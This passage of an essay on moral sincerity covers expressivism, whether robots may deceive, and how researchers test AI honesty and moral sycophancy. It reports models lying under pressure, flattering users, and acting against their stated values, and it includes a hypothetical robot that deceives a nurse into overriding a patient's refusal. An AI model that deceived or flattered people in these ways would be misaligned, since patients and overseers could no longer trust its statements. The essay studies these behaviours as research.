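Woods argues that the parity makes a false prediction. If calling murder wrong expressed disapproval in the way that ordinary assertion expresses belief, then "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" should sound as absurd as Moore's sentence. He thinks it doesn't. We wouldn't trust the speaker, but we understand what he is saying. "Murder is wrong, but I don't believe it is wrong", however, does sound just as absurd. Woods concludes that expressivists can't model their account of expression on the link between assertion and belief.

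His evidence was his own sense of how the sentences sound. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, asked English speakers recruited online whether such sentences made sense. They compared sentences about the speaker ("but I don't disapprove of it") with sentences about somebody else ("but Bill doesn't disapprove of it"), and made the same comparison using "think that it is wrong" in place of "disapprove of it". To keep people's opinions of murder from affecting the results, they also tested sentences about volunteering, eating meat and "what she did".

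| Wording of the first half | People analysed | "…but I don't disapprove of it" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Murder is wrong" | 48 of 80 | accepted about as often as chance |
| "Murder is wrong under any circumstance" | 53 of 100 | accepted less often than chance |
| "Murder is wrong, that's my opinion" | 54 of 60 | accepted less often than chance |

In all three experiments, people accepted the "disapprove" sentences less often when they were about the speaker than when they were about someone else. The gap was smaller than for the "think" sentences, so Woods was right that the two differ, though he underrated how odd the "disapprove" versions sound. Adding "that's my opinion" significantly widened the gap for "disapprove", while adding "under any circumstance" had no detectable effect on it. This suggests some people had read "murder is wrong" as a norm-proposition about what society thinks.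 The results cover only people who hear Moore's original oddity clearly, because Soria-Ruiz and Franzén excluded those who didn't, including 32 of the 80 in the first of these experiments.

The experiments support a link between moral claims and disapproval, but a looser one than the link between assertion and belief. That is awkward for expressivists who think that moral claims express disapproval. Their view would also make it hard for a robot to make moral claims sincerely. A robot might never force drugs on patients, and might stop others from doing so, without having anything like a feeling of disapproval. If "forcing drugs on patients is wrong" expressed disapproval, the robot would be insincere whenever it said it.

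Gibbard's expressivism has a different problem. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén think it clearly acceptable to say "Murder is wrong, but I nevertheless plan to do it", though they didn't test this sentence. Gibbard could reply that the speaker is weak-willed and that his plan to murder conflicts with another plan. A sentence closer to Gibbard's earlier view is "Murder is wrong, but I don't accept any norm against it". Woods concedes a sentence like this may sound incoherent, but he thinks we may hear "accept a norm against it" as "believe that it is wrong", in which case the oddity is no evidence for expressivism.

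The account of insincerity doesn't depend on whether cognitivists or expressivists are right. Both can agree that someone who urges a norm implies that she accepts it, even if they disagree about what accepting it consists in. The robot that tells the nurse "refusals don't matter" couldn't sensibly add "but I don't accept that". It gives her the false belief that it accepts this norm.

### Ought a robot ever to deceive?

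The robot needs only factual beliefs to plan a deception. It has to predict that the nurse will trust it and will give the drug if she thinks the patient is confused. It needs a normative belief to judge whether it ought to go ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly separates the two questions. It discusses what lying and deceiving are but leaves open when they are wrong.

Some philosophers build a norm into the definition of lying. For Alan Donagan, only a statement to a "fully responsible and rational" person can be a lie, so nobody can lie to a person whose mind is impaired by illness. A robot with this definition and a rule against lying could tell confused patients falsehoods without breaking the rule. If its builders had set the threshold for confusion too low, it could do the same to patients who were only tired. If the definition contained no norm, the robot would have to count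 these falsehoods as lies and would need a reason to tell them.

Will Bridewell, a computer scientist, and Alistair Isaac, a philosopher, argue that robots sometimes need to deceive people in "White Lies and Silver Tongues: Why Robots Need to Deceive (and How)", an essay in the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*. Much deceptive speech is tactful or kind, and they think robots can't take a full part in social life without deceiving. To deceive well, or to notice others deceiving, a robot must work out what people believe. It must also recognise what they call an ulterior motive, a goal that takes priority over the norms of conversation, such as saying only what is true. They hold that we should judge a deceptive robot by its ulterior motive, not by whether its words are true.

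Suppose a patient with dementia asks the robot every evening where her husband is. He died years ago, and each time somebody tells her, she grieves as if for the first time. To spare her pain, the robot could say "he isn't here just now". This is true, but it deceives her, because the robot says it to make her think he is alive. If the robot said the same thing to make her sign a form before he "came back", the false belief would be the same and only the motive would be worse. On Isaac and Bridewell's view, the robot may be doing right in the first case and is doing wrong in the second.

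Many people share this judgment. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) reports a survey of almost 500 people, who found it acceptable for a robot to lie about the outside world to spare someone pain, but not to lie about its own capabilities. They might well also object to a robot that falsely claims to accept a norm, since it too misrepresents itself, but the survey covered capabilities, not values. The survey establishes only norm-propositions, which are claims about what norms people accept, so someone who thinks that patients with dementia are owed the truth can accept all its findings.

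The law also distinguishes between kinds of deception. According to Starace and colleagues, the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that use deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The kind answer about the husband would probably be allowed, since it is hard to see what significant harm it does. Insincere moral advice might be prohibited if the robot, by pretending to accept a norm, led a nurse to force a drug on a patient who then came to harm.

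Judging robots by their motives is dangerous because a robot's motives depend on its normative beliefs, which may be wrong. The robot that trolls taught to ignore refusals would think it had a good motive for telling the nurse that the patient was confused. If it also had a strict rule against deceiving staff, it would still believe that refusals don't matter, but it would tell the nurse so when she asked, and she could keep it out of room 14.

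## How can an AI system's sincerity about values be tested?

If a robot tells a nurse whatever she wants to hear, she can't find out whether it respects patients' refusals by asking it. Researchers can already test for this kind of dishonesty about facts, and tests of sincerity about values use parts of the same method.

### Testing honesty about facts

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared what language models say under pressure with what they say when nobody is pressing them. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For each example:

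1. They gave the model a prompt that made a false answer tempting, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would spoil.
2. They asked the model about the same proposition three times without the temptation. If the answer was a plain yes or no, they added two indirect questions.
3. A second language model worked out which answer each reply committed the model to, and a program compared the answers.

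Ren and colleagues treat whatever the model says consistently without pressure as its belief, and count a contradictory reply under pressure as a lie. They don't count a lie when the neutral answers conflict, which they record as the model having no belief, or when it dodges the question under pressure, which they record as an evasion. They labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them.

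Most of the 30 models tested lied often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but not more honest (−0.60), and this result may hold for longer. A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure counts as honest on this test, so a model that knows the truth has more opportunities to lie.

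None of the propositions is normative. Ren and colleagues left out subjective and widely debated questions so that every lie would be about a verifiable fact.

Their method could still cover norm-propositions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that one of MASK's six kinds of prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. A researcher could give the robot the ward's code and a reason to misreport it, then check its answer against the code. Testing whether the robot itself accepts the code is harder.

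### What changes when the claim is a norm

MASK's lie score doesn't need an answer key, because it compares the model's replies with each other. Known facts still help researchers check their neutral prompts. If a capable model answered one by saying that Paris isn't in France, they would suspect a problem with the prompt. But when a model answers that refusals must be respected, no answer key can help them decide whether it accepts this or has learned that people like to hear it.

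Pressure is also harder to separate from argument. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claim new evidence, since these might change a model's belief instead of pressuring it to lie. But a ward manager who complains that missed doses are endangering patients is both pressuring the robot and giving it a reason. Suppose the robot first says that staff must respect refusals, then says that they may override them. It may have changed its mind, it may still accept the rule and be flattering the manager, or it may never have had a settled view and give whatever verdict suits the conversation.

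*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Atwell and colleagues that might separate flattery from a change of mind. They treat flattery as revising a belief irrationally in response to what the user thinks. For a factual belief, an agent can use probability theory to work out how much to revise it, given how reliable the user is. But how much the robot should change its view on refusals after the manager's complaint depends on how much a missed dose matters compared with a patient's wishes, which is a normative question.

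### Siding with both parties

Even when it's unclear who is right in a quarrel, a test can show whether a model sides with whoever is speaking. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had sided with the poster in every case. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other party's point of view. In one pair, someone refuses to help their mother, who had said "you know nothing", and the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Gemini blamed only the mother, while GPT-4o told both that they weren't at fault.

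If N(p) is 1 when the model answers "not at fault" to story p and 0 otherwise, and p′ is the rewritten story, the score over n pairs is

(1/n) Σ N(p<sub>i</sub>) · N(p′<sub>i</sub>)

The 11 models averaged 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 15%, GPT-5 22% and Llama-3-8B 68%. The test doesn't depend on the forum's verdicts being right, because a model with unusual morals could blame the poster every time and still score 0, as long as it acquitted only the other party.

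A high score is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. Models had to answer "at fault" or "not at fault", so a model that sincerely thought neither party had done much wrong would answer "not at fault" for both. The two stories may also differ in substance. Wang's five-week course project from 2026, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

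Cheng and colleagues' own attempts to reduce the effect also raise doubts about whether the models are flattering the narrator. If they were, they should do it much less when the story has no first-person narrator. But rewriting the stories in the third person lowered GPT-4o's score only from 40% to 35% and raised Llama-3.3-70B's from 67% to 68%. Perhaps the models believe whichever account they read, as people who have heard only one side often do, and the third-person version is still one-sided.

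Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test with 1,000 pairs on newer models, using both each model's programming interface (API) and its public app. DeepSeek-V4-Flash acquitted both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43% in the app. ChatGPT-5.3 instead acquitted both parties more often in the app, by 24.2 percentage points. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which feature of the apps caused the differences, though apps often add their own instructions.

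The apps were given every pair three times, and in 91.4% of cases the outcome was the same each time, so the double acquittals are mostly not random noise. But a model can give consistent verdicts within each setting and still give different verdicts in different settings, as DeepSeek's did. A hospital that tested its robot through one interface and ran it through another might learn little about how it would answer the nurse.

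### Comparing what a model says with what it does

A researcher can also compare a model's stated values with its choices. *Principled Under Pressure* (October 2026) describes a careful version of this test. The model first answers a third-person question about what would be right in a scenario. It then faces the same situation as an agent, and the researcher logs which action it takes. The test needs no answer key because it compares the model's own judgment with its own action.

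Some studies that seem to test whether a system acts on its stated values examine only its judgments. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Nunes and colleagues found "moral hypocrisy" in language models in 2024, meaning a gap between abstract principles and judgments about concrete cases. A person with that gap may just have phrased the principle carelessly. For example, almost everyone who says that harming people is wrong makes an exception for surgeons.

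In a further experiment, Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes, including honest ones (returning a lost wallet with the cash intact) and dishonest ones (falsifying a financial report). They used these choices to estimate how much more each model valued honesty than dishonesty, and compared this with how often it lied on MASK. Models that valued honesty more tended to lie less. The correlation was −0.52 across all examples, and stronger when they excluded those in which the model had no consistent belief. Stated preferences therefore give some evidence about conduct, at least when comparing models with each other, but they don't show whether a particular model will act on them.

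An agent that acts against its own moral judgment isn't necessarily insincere, since weak-willed people usually mean what they say. Language models may fail to act on their judgments for a more mechanical reason. *Principled Under Pressure* reports earlier work suggesting that models form a broad grasp of morality while they learn to predict text, and that later training adds a separate mechanism for refusing requests, which draws on only a narrow part of that grasp. A robot built on such a model might say that forcing pills on someone is wrong and then do it, because nothing connects its judgment to its action.

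The reasons a model gives can also fail to match its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models using stages of moral development, a psychological scale that ranks reasons such as avoiding punishment low and reasons based on general principles high. Some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. The paper's hypothesis is that training taught them the style of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. If that is correct, a robot's long explanation of why it respects patients' dignity does not show that it does.

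On Yalcin's functional account, a robot accepts the norm that guides its actions, so when its words and actions conflict, its actions are better evidence of which norm it accepts. The robot's claim to accept the rule about refusals would then be false, though the robot might be honestly mistaken about itself.

### How far verdicts move

Both designs assume that there is a settled norm for the model to express or betray. One can test this by changing the case and watching the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with 22 models and 302 dilemmas, in each of which the model could keep or break a moral rule such as "do not kill". They then made one of three changes:

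- **Consequences**: the text spells out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent.
- **Emotion**: it describes the victims' suffering vividly.
- **Relationship**: it replaces a stranger with someone close, so that the hostages become "your family".

Models' answers also depend on how a question is asked. Sauter and Schirmer therefore put every version of the story to each model 60 times, using three question formats, both orders of the two options and ten repetitions of each combination. They averaged the results to isolate the effect of changing the story. Most changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

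Models that followed the rules most firmly in the original dilemmas changed their answers about as much as the others in the altered versions. A robot that always respects a patient's refusal in a plain test case may therefore still override it when the patient's daughter is crying in the corridor.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, judgments shifted by 12.2 points when the victim was someone close, 10.5 when the text described suffering, and 8.3 when it spelled out consequences. Most models shifted most in response to consequences. Many philosophers would defend giving weight to all three, so a verdict that changes with them may reflect a settled but complicated norm rather than a fault.

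Rephrasing a question gives nobody a reason to change a verdict. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked models to place themselves on a seven-point scale between two options in moral dilemmas, and rephrased a fifth of the dilemmas twice. Depending on the model, the favourite answer stayed the same under all three wordings in only 50 to 75% of the rephrased dilemmas. The shifts were probably small, since each model ranked the dilemmas in nearly the same order whichever wording it read.

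Wang and Koch also varied whom they attributed a view to while keeping the view the same. They told each model that a position it hadn't favoured was its own previous answer, the user's, or another AI's. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted position to its original one in 91% of cases when the position was attributed to itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user, and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. Newer models changed position much less often. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted position in 12% of cases when told it was its own earlier answer, and the rate was only 5 points lower when told it was another AI's.

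The position is identical each time, so any difference in the model's response must come from who is said to hold it. A model that follows the user more readily than another AI may be flattering the user, or it may reasonably trust people more than machines. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* found that models' moral ratings moved most consistently towards a user's when the user disapproved of the act, while strong approval had a weak or even opposite effect. Simple flattery would move ratings equally whether the user approved or disapproved.

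Models seem to hold factual beliefs more firmly than moral ones. In their main experiment, Wang and Koch gave models arguments for positions at various distances from their own. On moral dilemmas, models moved towards nearby positions and much less towards distant ones. When the researchers tested four of the models on 17 factual questions, this pattern mostly disappeared, and Qwen-3.7-Max didn't move at all. Seventeen questions is a small sample, but the result suggests that a method designed for factual beliefs will more often yield the "no belief" case when applied to norms.

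### Insincere or unsettled?

Suppose a nurse asks the robot whether staff may override a clear-headed patient's refusal, and it says no. The ward manager then complains about the danger of missed doses and asks the same question, and the robot says yes. Researchers repeat both conversations ten times and get the same answers every time.

We would expect these answers if the robot accepts the rule about refusals and flatters the manager. We would expect exactly the same answers if it has no view and gives whichever verdict fits the nurse's talk of dignity or the manager's talk of danger. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should therefore still think so. The ten repetitions don't help, because a verdict that depends on the conversation will be the same each time the conversation is repeated.

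The researchers need cases in which the explanations make different predictions. They could put the robot in charge of the tray in new conversations, where nobody has given an opinion, and word the case differently each time. They could then add the manager's facts about missed doses to the patient's chart and leave the manager out of the conversation.

| Evidence | It flatters the manager | It has no settled view | The manager changed its mind |
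| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says no to the nurse and yes to the manager | expected | expected | expected |
| Decides about the tray, with nobody's opinion given | leaves it | depends on the wording | leaves it |
| Decides again, with the danger of missed doses in the chart | leaves it | depends on the wording | gives the drug |

Suppose a robot that accepts the rule would leave the tray 95% of the time, and one with no view would leave it half the time, depending on the wording. The probability of leaving it under five different wordings is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 for the first robot and 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 for the second. If the robot leaves the tray all five times, an observer who began with even odds should be about 96% confident that it accepts the rule (0.77 / 0.80). The observer can then use the chart to tell flattery from a change of mind. If the robot still leaves the tray when it reads about the danger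 of missed doses, the manager's facts didn't persuade it, so his presence probably explains the "yes".

An AI system's choices can be as hard to interpret as its answers, even about plain facts. In a 2023 project, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 with a judge that rewarded false statements about fruit. Afterwards it answered that bananas were green whether its prompt called them yellow or green. Because the answer never changed, it didn't show what the model believed, so the researchers gave the model choices to make. It suggested that a child who loved yellow should paint an apple, as though it believed bananas were green, but it also suggested a banana to add a splash of yellow to a still life, as though it believed they were yellow.

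Two choices were too few to show whether GPT-3.5 was lying about bananas or no longer had a settled view of their colour. The hospital would need many more choices in the tray case, and each new wording could change something morally relevant. If the patient in one version has a young child, for example, a robot that gives her the drug may be following an exception to the rule. The researchers would have to decide which differences between cases are morally irrelevant before they could treat inconsistent decisions as evidence that the robot has no settled view, and people who disagree about refusals may disagree about that too.
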